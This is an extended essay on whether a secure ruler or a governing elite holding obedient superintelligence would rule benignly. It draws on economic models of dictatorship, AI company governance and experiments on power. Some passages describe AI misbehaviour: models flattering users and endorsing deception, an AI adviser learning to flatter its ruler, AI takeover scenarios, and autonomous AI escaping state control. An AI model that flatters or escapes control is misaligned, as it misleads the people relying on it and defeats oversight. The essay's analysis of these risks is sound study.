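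Herd thinks nearly everyone is "basically good", meaning that they wish others more good than ill. He includes even most people classed as psychopaths. He believes the powerful are somewhat worse than average but usually care for their children and pets. He also expects them to improve, because "secure power probably purifies". A secure ruler might at first make people celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour, but over decades or centuries he would hear critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and settle on something like "libertarian utilitarianism". Here that means letting people live as they like and promoting their well-being while keeping plenty for his own projects.

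Herd gives a 90–99% chance that such a ruler would bring about a good or very good future, one that both its inhabitants and most thoughtful people today would approve of. He gives a 1–10% chance that the ruler would be truly horrible, with extreme sadism or no empathy. These two outcomes account for all the probability, but Herd also lists other dangers, such as a decent ruler who never accepts that conscious AI systems can suffer, or one who erases whole cultures or ends moral progress. His estimates are consistent only if these dangers are nearly impossible in the long run, so he has to assume that the ruler will eventually correct his mistakes.

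He says that the numbers are guesses and that the whole matter is "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He thinks a pause would be better. He would keep today's freely downloadable models widely available and limit access only once AI can create new superweapons or rapidly build better AI.

The historical evidence is thin. Herd says that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom comes from asking two AI models. He also says that in every case he has come across, people inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons, but the Holocaust is an obvious exception. Nazi Germany used trains and guards during a war to murder people whose labour it badly needed. Herd could attribute this to ignorance, since the Nazis held false beliefs about Jews, but they could easily have learned the truth and did not want to.

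He also argues that history is a poor guide because no ruler has ever been truly secure. That may be right, but it also means history can't show that security improves rulers. Laboratory studies of power provide little more evidence because their stakes are small. The claim that security improves rulers rests mostly on the observation that people behave better when they are comfortable and safe.

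One reader objected that greed is no excuse, because what separates decent people from others is whether they will hurt someone for gain. Herd replied that there would no longer be anything to gain by hurting people. That reply works for money and land, but less well for status, which even unlimited wealth cannot give to everyone. A ruler who wants people to look up to him may care a great deal about what they think and say.

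### Better defences, yes-men and complacency

cousin_it reads the same history differently. Leopold II was good to Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, and the difference was how much power he had over each. Nor is it safe for people when a ruler has no use for them. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and they were in its way. A ruler rich enough to keep us all as favourites could also create new creatures that he liked better. Even a kind one might force his religion or ideology on everybody.

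Herd relies on the AI to keep the ruler honest, but cousin_it expects rulers to demand a yes-man, as they always have. Herd replies that the ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember asking, so fooling himself this way would be harder than ordinary self-deception. But he concedes in another footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to tell his AI to be sycophantic.

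cousin_it argues that the weapons needed to threaten the world change as defenses improve. Someone else's AI can design a cure for a virus made in a basement, police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a national intelligence agency's AI can stop a cyberattack from a home computer. Bigger weapons are also easier to detect. He admits that some inventions might be exceptions, but he thinks overlords are a much more certain danger.

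The dispute is largely about how often defence fails. In the earlier example, a million people between them attempt about one catastrophe a year. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a disaster is about 1% in any year, 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. If they stop 99.99%, it is about 1% over a century. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and it could differ from one weapon to another. Defence depends on speed as well as skill. In January 2020 scientists designed one of the main Covid vaccines within days, but regulators did not authorise it until December.

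A single ruler looks better in this comparison because Herd treats his character as a risk the world takes only once. This is right if the first ruler lives forever or hands power back. But if rulers die and are replaced, and each ruler has a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least one of ten rulers is horrible is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Another reader doubted that comfort improves people. Moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant surprises, and a ruler with a superyacht and endless entertainment could avoid both. The reader imagined giving the same AI to a three-year-old whose mind matured only on request. The child would get everything it asked for and might never ask to grow up. Herd assumes that a ruler will eventually choose to reflect, but the ruler might first alter his own mind in a way that makes reflection less likely.

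Reflection also may not lead where Herd expects. The reader compared Herd's confidence to that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without trying to worship God. An AI adviser would also influence the result, since it could honestly tell the ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian. Herd answered that his argument doesn't need rulers to change their values, because the average person's present goodwill would be enough. That position is more modest and easier to defend, but it removes the main protection against a well-meaning ruler's permanent mistakes, which makes the 90–99% figure harder to justify.

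Both men assume that the AI obeys. But even an obedient AI would have to interpret its orders. An order to settle Mars, for example, does not specify how much of the Earth to use up. A superintelligence would have to guess what the ruler wanted in thousands of such cases, including some where he had no settled view, and its guesses might shape the future as much as his character did.

### Seizing power and receiving it

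Herd's estimate also depends on how the ruler came to power. Tom Davidson raised this problem in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note comparing a world conquered by a person using AI with one conquered by AI itself. He argues that most people would never try to take over, and that those who would are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. Humans can also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely of AI. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

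The effect can be large even if horrible people are rare. Suppose 2% of the people who could take over the world are horrible, and half of them would do it, compared with 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 people who could take over, 10 horrible ones and 49 others would do so, and about 17% of the resulting rulers would be horrible. These figures are invented, but horrible people will be overrepresented among rulers whenever they are more willing than others to seize power.

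Davidson himself qualifies the argument. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on what they want for the distant future, so a usurper might still have tolerable goals. He also agrees with Herd that cruelty is often a means to an end, so a conqueror might behave better once he was secure. Herd adds that an AI adviser might persuade decent people to seize power by warning them that someone worse otherwise would. If this worked on a quarter of the decent people in the example, the share of horrible rulers would fall to about 4%, but only because decent people were carrying out coups on an AI's advice.

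Appointed leaders are selected differently. Whoever appoints them can look for good character and refuse anyone who seems too eager, although ambitious people are often good at hiding their ambition. The appointers can also require them to share power with colleagues and serve for a limited time. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, worry that the first organisation to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do) might become a de facto world government. They prefer a coalition of democratic countries with fixed, weighted votes and an explicitly temporary mandate. In their deliberately simple model, any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders share control and all of them would have to agree to this, the risk is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

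This result depends more on each leader having a veto, and on the leaders being independent, than on the size of the group. If any three of the four could take over the project, the risk would be 2.7%, and if any two could, it would be 18%, hardly better than one leader alone. A commenter on the note pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement could capture several governments at once. If the four leaders were all alike half the time, the risk with unanimous voting would rise from 0.16% to about 10%.

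### From one secure ruler to a governing elite

The debate compared rule by one person or a few with a world where a great many people own AI that could help them conquer it. cousin_it defended the second, but few proposals for governing AI resemble it. Companies already sell access to powerful models while keeping the models themselves and refusing some requests. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with a US-only project, a global one under the United Nations, and well-regulated private companies. It tentatively prefers the international project, despite some concern about bureaucracy and concentrated power. All these options keep the most dangerous systems away from the general public without giving them to an unaccountable ruler. Herd himself says that a small group would be much better if a democratic system directed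 it. His case against giving everyone superintelligence could therefore be entirely right without supporting elite rule.

His argument also changes when a group replaces the single ruler. A ruler with no rivals has nobody to fear, but the members of a ruling elite still have reasons to lie to each other, hoard and strike first. Herd thinks that a small cooperative group would have most of the advantages of a single ruler and would be safer, because one cruel member's wishes would be averaged with those of the others. His condition is that the AI must be built so that no member can gain from a power struggle.

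Members of a selectorate can restrain a leader because they can remove him, but on Herd's account the threat of removal is part of what makes leaders dangerous. A defender of elite rule can argue that colleagues restrain each other, or that perfect security makes rulers kind, but cannot easily rely fully on both. Much more experience supports the first argument, since many governments have had some form of collective leadership and none has had perfect security.

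Herd's reasoning supports any existing autocracy even less. He thinks several rivals, each with powerful AI, would be much riskier than one ruler, because competition would make them frightened and prone to self-serving beliefs. The only such standoff he finds fairly plausible is between the United States and China. While it lasted, neither government would have the security that is supposed to make power benign, and nobody has proposed a peaceful way for one of them to get it.

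### The founders of an AI company as a possible elite

If superintelligence came soon, the few people in control might be a company's leaders. Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has described its governance arrangements in unusual detail. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance that purpose against the interests of its shareholders and of others affected by its conduct.

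Through their own company, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share pays nothing, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not weaken their control. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

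A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The four now serving include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust is closer than the founders are to an appointed group of guardians. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description by a LessWrong writer published shortly before the filing, reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that their governing agreement is not public. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule in the filing that the board must decide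 whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

Observers disagree about who would win a serious conflict. The trust formally controls most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as their share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Outsiders will not gain much more say once the founders' share is gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need longer to replace the board, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

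OpenAI's experience suggests that formal powers over a company's leader may not hold in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's non-profit foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and that its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

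None of these people seized power in Davidson's sense. They founded companies, persuaded investors and hired staff who could have gone elsewhere, which probably selects for ambition more than for cruelty. But nobody chose them to govern a country, and success in building AI is no better evidence of moral judgement than success in building missiles, which was Dahl's example. MacAskill and Hadshar add that nobody has tested corporate governance as a way of controlling political power, and that a chief executive with superintelligence might outwit the board or ignore it.

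They still think a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the state starts with far more force and can watch the company or take it over. Herd also expects governments to step in, and he thinks the US president will probably end up in charge of the leading AI. Voters would then have chosen the person who holds the power he describes before that power existed, so he recommends putting a lot of effort into the 2028 presidential election.

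## Models of when rulers without elections serve the public

Herd expects a secure ruler to govern well because most people are mildly kind. Economists who study dictatorship usually start with a selfish ruler and ask when serving the public would still be in his interest. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real government, but to build one, economists have to specify who can remove whom, what each person gains and what each person knows. We can then change one assumption, such as how difficult repression is, and work out what follows.

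### Bandits and insiders

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. Roving bandits take everything they find and move on, so people have little reason to plant or build. If one bandit settles down, drives off the others and takes a regular share as tax, he gains whenever his subjects produce more. Suppose this "stationary bandit" takes half of what they earn. A drainage scheme that costs him 1 million and raises their earnings by 3 million brings him 1.5 million, so he builds it. He won't build one that raises their earnings by 1.5 million at the same cost, because he would only get back 750,000.

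Olson's autocrat also has to expect to stay in power. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, he gains more by seizing it if he will probably fall within ten years, but more by taxing it if he expects to rule for thirty. Olson therefore prefers a secure autocrat to a frightened one, as Herd does, though Olson's autocrat doesn't need goodwill.

The economist Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by the stationary bandit model. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), he objected that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or some stranger goal, instead of revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose might also resist reform harder, fearing that a richer, freer society would overthrow him.

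Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that a leader spends public money to keep the support of the insiders who could remove him. Their "selectorate theory" calls these insiders the "winning coalition" and the wider pool they come from the "selectorate". A leader might have 100 million to spend, either on gifts to his supporters or on clean water worth 500 to every citizen. If he depends on 100 generals, he can give each of them a million, which they would prefer to the water. If he depends on a million voters, the gifts come to only 100 each, and the voters would prefer the water. So, according to the theory, the more people a leader needs, the more he spends on things that benefit everyone.

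This explains well why elections help, but not as well why some small ruling groups govern tolerably while others loot the country.

### When insiders remove a bad leader

Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) noticed that autocracies include both more very good and more very bad performers than democracies do. So in *Making Autocracy Work*, they asked when insiders who answer to nobody would still punish a leader for failing the public.

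Their model has two groups of citizens and two terms of office. The leader comes from the ruling group, whose insiders form the selectorate. In each term he makes a decision that affects everyone, such as whether to give a dam contract to the best builder. The right choice is worth Δ to every citizen, including him. The wrong choice is worth nothing to citizens, but it gives a bad leader a private gain *r*, such as a bribe. This gain varies from term to term, with a mean of μ, and is always larger than Δ. *G*(*x*) is the probability that *r* is below *x*. The leader also divides public revenue and always favours his own group. Members of a group receive an extra amount τ when one of their own is in power.

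A share π of possible leaders are good and never take the bribe. Insiders can't tell in advance who is good, but they see whether the public received Δ. If they remove the leader, an open contest for power follows, and their group wins it with probability γ.

The solution works backwards from the second term:

1. Nobody can punish a leader in the last term, so good leaders choose correctly and bad ones take *r*. Insiders therefore expect nothing from a leader they know to be bad, and πΔ from an untested replacement.
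2. Removing the leader exposes insiders to a 1 − γ chance of losing their group's favours. They remove a leader who failed only if (1 − γ)τ is less than πΔ.
3. A bad leader who keeps his office expects to gain μ in the second term. If he loses it, he becomes an ordinary member of his group, who expects πΔ and shares the risk to its favours. Office is therefore worth μ − πΔ + (1 − γ)τ to him.
4. Behaving well in the first term earns him Δ and keeps him in office. Cheating earns him *r* and costs him the office. He behaves well if *r* is less than Δ + μ − πΔ + (1 − γ)τ.
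5. Now suppose he can cheat and then pay a cost *b* to repress the selectorate. Cheating costs him either his office or *b*, whichever is less.

So if the insiders are willing to act, a bad leader behaves well with probability

*G*(Δ + min{*b*, μ − πΔ + (1 − γ)τ}).

If they are not willing, he loses nothing by cheating and always does it.

An example with invented numbers shows how sharply the result can change. Let Δ = 1, π = 0.4, τ = 2 and γ = 0.9, and let *r* be uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, so that μ = 2. If the insiders remove the leader, they lose 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average and gain 0.4, so they will remove him. Office is worth 2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8 to the leader. If repression costs more than that, he behaves well whenever *r* is below 2.8, which happens 90% of the time.

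| Situation (illustrative numbers) | A bad leader behaves if *r* is below | Chance that a bad leader behaves | Chance of good policy, counting good leaders too |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, repression too costly to use | 2.8 | 90% | 94% |
| γ = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 55% |
| γ = 0.9, *b* = 0 | 1 | 0% | 40% |
| γ = 0.7, any *b* | 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Democracy divided by group, even odds of re-election | 1.8 | 40% | 64% |

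When γ falls to 0.7, the insiders would lose 0.6 on average by removing the leader, more than the 0.4 they would gain, so they keep him. The change is abrupt. With costly repression, a bad leader behaves well 99% of the time if γ is 0.81 and never if it is 0.79, because the insiders are safe enough to remove him at the higher value, not because they are kinder.

The leader could also bribe the insiders. In the example with γ = 0.9, each of them loses 0.2 by keeping a bad leader, so each would accept a bribe of that size. Bribing five insiders would cost him 1 in total, and he would behave well only half the time. Bribing twenty would cost 4, more than the office is worth, so he would again behave well 90% of the time. A selectorate can therefore discipline a leader without being public-spirited, provided it has enough members.

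The last row of the table uses Besley and Kudamatsu's version of a democracy in which people vote by group. The opposition's voters would gain only 0.6 by keeping a leader they knew to be good and would give up favours worth 2, so they vote against him whatever he does. This weakens his reason to behave. Such a democracy does worse than an autocracy with a secure selectorate but better than one with easy repression or nervous insiders. Besley and Kudamatsu rank democracies whose voters reward good policy above all of these, though they note that an autocracy could sometimes beat even the best democracy.

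The comparison makes the successful autocracy look better than it is because it counts only the decision that affects everyone. The excluded group gets the dam but never its share of the revenue. Besley and Kudamatsu acknowledge this omission, which is serious when judging whether a government shares benefits widely.

Besley and Kudamatsu also looked for selectorates in the histories of successful autocracies. After Mao's death in 1976, members of China's Politburo gradually moved power from his successor, Hua Guofeng, to Deng Xiaoping, apparently because they disliked Hua's attempt to continue Mao's policies. As the model requires, the party's hold on power did not depend on Hua. Franco's Spain was also successful, but Besley and Kudamatsu admit that it doesn't fit their theory very well.

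The mechanism can also stop working over time. A bad leader behaves well to pass for a good one, which works only while insiders are unsure about his character. Gilli and Li (2019), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, built a variant in which insiders know his character from the start, and found that his reason to behave well can disappear. They suggest this is one reason dictators often get worse over time. Robert Mugabe began by expanding health care and schooling in Zimbabwe, where life expectancy reached 59 years in 1990 and then fell to 37 by 2005. AIDS caused much of that fall, so the figures are weaker evidence about Mugabe than they seem. Herd expected secure rulers to improve over the decades, but this model gives a reason to expect the opposite.

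### Cheaper repression

Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. Automated weapons could similarly reduce the cost and labour of using force. Both would lower *b*, and in the example a fall in *b* to 0.5 cuts the chance of good policy from 94% to 55%. If obedient AI made repression free, the chance would be 40%, the share of good leaders. Good policy would then depend entirely on the leader's character, which is what Herd and cousin_it were arguing about. If Davidson is right that people who seize power are worse than average, the share of good leaders among them is lower than the share of people in the general population who would be good leaders.

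AI could also help the ruling group against outsiders, which would raise γ. In this model, a higher γ improves policy as long as *b* stays high, because a party that did not fear a popular revolt would be freer to dismiss a bad leader. But this would require surveillance of the public that did not also help the leader watch his colleagues, and secret police have rarely worked that way. Much would depend on whether a committee or one man controlled the system.

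The insiders may also become more dependent on the ruler. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warns that the AI booms in China and America could create a new class of elites subservient to the ruler. In the model, insiders who would lose their fortunes if the leader fell have a low γ, and they will not remove him however badly he governs.

How far *b* would fall is uncertain. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that any system for predicting disloyalty forces rulers to choose between false alarms and missed threats. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the government. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will pick out 4,500 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, many of whom will be angry. A system set to flag fewer people might pick out only 5,000 innocent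 people but miss most of the plotters. According to the article, this trade-off is why China's government has swung between tightening its controls and abruptly loosening them.

This problem is much smaller when the ruler is watching his own circle. Among 300 senior officials, the same 1% error rate produces three false alarms, and a cautious ruler might fire all three officials. AI could therefore protect a leader from his colleagues well before it protects him from the public. In the model, that order is worse for the public, because his colleagues are the ones who discipline him.

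Economists have only begun to model AI itself in this role. In *AI-tocracy dynamics*, Gomes models a regime that can invest in digital surveillance. He varies how well the surveillance works, and in some of his simulations the regime settles into a deeply autocratic steady state. Such simulations can show that an outcome is consistent with their assumptions, but not how likely it is.

These models assume that the AI does what the ruler wants. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will escape the control of authoritarian states as much as democratic ones. A ruler who replaced his generals with such systems could still be removed, but by AI that he understood less well than the generals. Veitch argues from legal philosophy and does not estimate how soon this might happen. If he is right, *b* might not stay low, but the public would hardly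 benefit from losing both its ruler and any control over the AI.

### The intelligence curse

Olson's bandit looks after his subjects because he lives off their work, but AI might do the work instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several economic models that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to run. In Olson's terms, suppose that the ruler collects half of any extra output, and that a school costs him 1 million and once raised workers' output by 3 million, which earned him 1.5 million. If machines now do nearly everything, the same school might raise output by only 100,000 and earn him 50,000, so he no longer has a selfish reason to build it.

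Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse. They compare AI to oil, which lets a government earn money without a healthy or educated population. Many oil states have neglected their people as a result. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse, because it would keep improving, would not run out, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. They argue that governments and companies will stop investing in people once they no longer need them.

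But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, ruled for nearly all of that time by Teodoro Obiang, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to threats of revolt, which pushed some rulers to buy their people's loyalty with welfare. Norway avoided the resource curse because it already had a strong democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil.

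Drago and Laine doubt that the possibility of revolt would protect people under an autocracy with advanced AI, because the state could spot nearly every threat and put down an uprising with drones. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the "intelligence curse". If they are right, AI would weaken every selfish motive considered so far: the ruler's need for taxable workers, his fear of colleagues and his fear of an uprising.

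Herd would again reply that generosity requires little sacrifice when there is abundance. If AI multiplied output a hundredfold, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average income.

Besley and Kudamatsu's model assumes that a bad leader always gains more from the wrong choice than from the right one, so a bad leader whom nobody can remove never chooses correctly. If *r*, the value of the bribe to him, can instead range from 0 to 2, he chooses correctly half the time, whenever the bribe is worth less than his own share of the benefit. The chance of good policy then rises from 40% to 70%. Abundance might make bribes less tempting, because extra money matters little to a leader who is already very rich.

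The reply is strong for food, medicine and housing. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers could already afford vaccines and clean water, which would have cost a small part of $8,000 a head, and a great many children died anyway. Obiang's circle might have shared more if it had been a thousand times richer, but nothing in the country's history suggests it.

However rich he is, a ruler may also have reasons to limit what he gives his citizens. Educated people who can organise freely may threaten him, as Cowen noted, so he might give them comfort but deny them independence. If several states are competing, money that one spends on its citizens can't go to data centres or weapons. Drago and Laine worry that a country paying its people an income would fall behind for this reason. Abundance makes it easy for a ruler to be generous only if he has few rivals and his own plans need only part of the wealth.

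### Ministers who are safe because they know little

The models so far assume that the leader knows which choice is right. Real rulers often don't, partly because their subordinates have reasons to mislead them. An official who reports a failure may lose his post, while one who reports success may be promoted before anybody checks.

Rulers also choose advisers who know less. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin were the first to formally model the trade-off between loyalty and competence, and they have since extended their work to explain why dictators make ruinous decisions late in their careers. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a ruler is sometimes vulnerable and doesn't know when. She can survive those moments by taking a precaution, but it leaves her worse off if she didn't need it. Her minister sees a warning sign, which is more accurate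 if he is more competent. He can report it and collect his wage, or hide it and hope that a victorious opposition will reward him. If he hides it and she survives, she punishes him.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. An able minister reads the signs correctly 90% of the time, so when he sees a warning, there is a 69% chance that she is vulnerable. He will betray her for any reward above about 3.2. For a mediocre minister, who is right 60% of the time, the chance is only 27%, so he will betray her only for a reward above about 14.3. The mediocre minister is more loyal because he is worse at judging when betrayal would be safe.

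A ruler who could retire peacefully might accept the risk an able minister poses in exchange for better advice, but one who expects to die if she loses power will choose a mediocre minister. Repression reduces the immediate threat but makes this problem worse over time. A ruler who has executed her opponents can expect the same treatment, so she has more to lose and picks still weaker advisers. She may end up in an "informational bubble" even though each of her decisions was rational.

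In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, a recent paper on the programme of the American Economic Association, Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja reach a similar trade-off in a different way. They model agents who might seize power for themselves. Competent agents earn the ruler more money but are also more dangerous to her.

Egorov and Sonin report that Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and that before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported the war. They also discuss Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Egorov and Sonin chose them for their bad outcomes. They mention that the United States, a democracy, started the 2003 Iraq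 war after badly underestimating its cost, although that mistake did not threaten American stability.

### Citizens who hide what they think

Even an honest minister may not know what the public wants. In September 1977 the CIA found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he had fled. Eight months before the end of his rule, his wife asked who Khomeini was. Khomeini privately doubted that the revolution would succeed. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains such surprises by what he calls preference falsification. People weigh the rewards and punishments for their public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting their private one, so while the opposition looks weak, many who hate the government will praise it.

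An example with ten citizens shows why the change can be sudden. One will protest alone, two will join if at least two others are already protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others. Only the first person protests, and the government looks safe. Then one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins, and each new protester brings in another until all ten are in the street. Nobody watching the day before could have seen how close the protest was to spreading. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applies the same idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communism misled one another as well as their rulers.

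A formal model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) only partly supports the "dictator's dilemma", the economist Ronald Wintrobe's term for the idea that the most repressive rulers are the least secure because they know the least. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a ruler is popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. In a mild regime, crowds might also cheer an unpopular ruler 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a cheering crowd then means a 68% chance that he is popular (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)), which may be enough to discourage his opponents. In a harsh regime where crowds cheer an unpopular ruler 80% of the time, it means only a 35% chance, so both the ruler and his opponents learn almost nothing from the cheering.

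The ruler can then either risk trusting the cheers or mobilise troops as a precaution. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, took that risk in December 1989 when he addressed a crowd that party officials had gathered in Bucharest. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later. But repression also makes troops cheaper to mobilise, because the security forces are already on the payroll. In the model's most repressive regimes, the ruler always mobilises troops and always survives, but never learns whether he needed them.

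AI could push more governments into this position. If automated police cost almost nothing to deploy, a ruler would lose one of his best reasons to find out what people think, because he would no longer need to know it to stay in power. Gehlbach and colleagues show that rulers can ease the dilemma by holding partly competitive elections, which give the public at least a little influence, but a ruler who is safe without such elections might not hold them.

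### Whether honest AI advisers would help

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a minister whom the opposition cannot reward never betrays the ruler, so the ruler can safely choose the most competent one available. An AI adviser seems to fit this description because it has no family to protect and no career under the next government. This is the best argument that AI would improve autocratic government. It applies most strongly to physical facts, such as the size of a harvest, which satellites and sensors can measure without relying on officials who would lie about it.

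The AI adviser's loyalty would still depend on the people who train, maintain and secure it. Even if the ruler's opponents could not bribe the AI, they could try to bribe an engineer, and the most skilled engineers would be best able to hide what they had done. A ruler who feared this might choose engineers for loyalty over skill, which would make the adviser worse.

AI also can't easily uncover opinions that people hide. People who know that a machine reads their messages will censor those too. AI might infer some discontent from what they buy or where they go, which would give a ruler more information than the Shah had. But in Kuran's account, a revolution can depend on how many others a person needs to see taking part before she joins, and she may not know that number herself until she has to decide.

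AI advisers can also flatter rulers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company attributed this partly to training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Companies have released newer models since then, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the cause is harder to remove because a system trained to please people will learn what pleases them. A ruler who trained an AI adviser on his own approval would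 teach it to flatter him as courtiers do.

Rulers could avoid much of this if they wanted to. They could train the adviser on whether its forecasts came true, keep a record of its mistakes, and ask the same question of separate systems that have no access to each other's answers. This would work well for harvests, prices and factory output, where results arrive every few months. It would work less well for decisions about wars and revolutions, where Egorov and Sonin's dictators failed, because these events are too rare and too different from one another to give an adviser much of a track record.

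Better advice would not change what the ruler wants, either. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, the bad leader already knows which choice is right and takes the bribe anyway. An honest adviser could help him find larger bribes, or warn him which colleagues were about to act against him. The adviser would help the public more if it also reported to the selectorate, or to everyone, because insiders can only punish failures they can see. But a ruler who wanted to stay in office would have good reason to keep its reports to himself.

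## Experiments and surveys on power, accountability and consent

Models of dictatorship rely on assumptions about how a bad leader responds to temptation. Experimenters can instead give people real power over others and count how many abuse it. The sums of money are small, but they choose leaders at random, so the results don't depend on whether selfish people are more eager for power.

### Leaders who can pay themselves

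Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), ran two such experiments at a Swiss business school. In the first, 162 of 478 students became leaders by lot. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. For a leader with one follower, the default payments were 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could accept these, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take another 50 points, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them another 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total.

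Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of enriching themselves at the group's expense. The chance was 61% with more followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

This doesn't prove that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so people with the same morals might have taken it more often. Three followers shared the 60-point loss, so each lost 20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may therefore have felt they were doing less harm. Real rulers are often in the same position, since stealing from a treasury costs each taxpayer very little.

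The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the option that hurt the group, and the experimenters told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each. After the fifth, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth, they received the more lucrative option. The other 96 continued as before. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

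Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test took less at first, but honesty did not measurably keep them from taking more as their power grew. This is a problem for Bell's proposal to promote officials whose colleagues can vouch for them, because good conduct in a junior post may not predict good conduct in a senior one. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but only 72 leaders gained power, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

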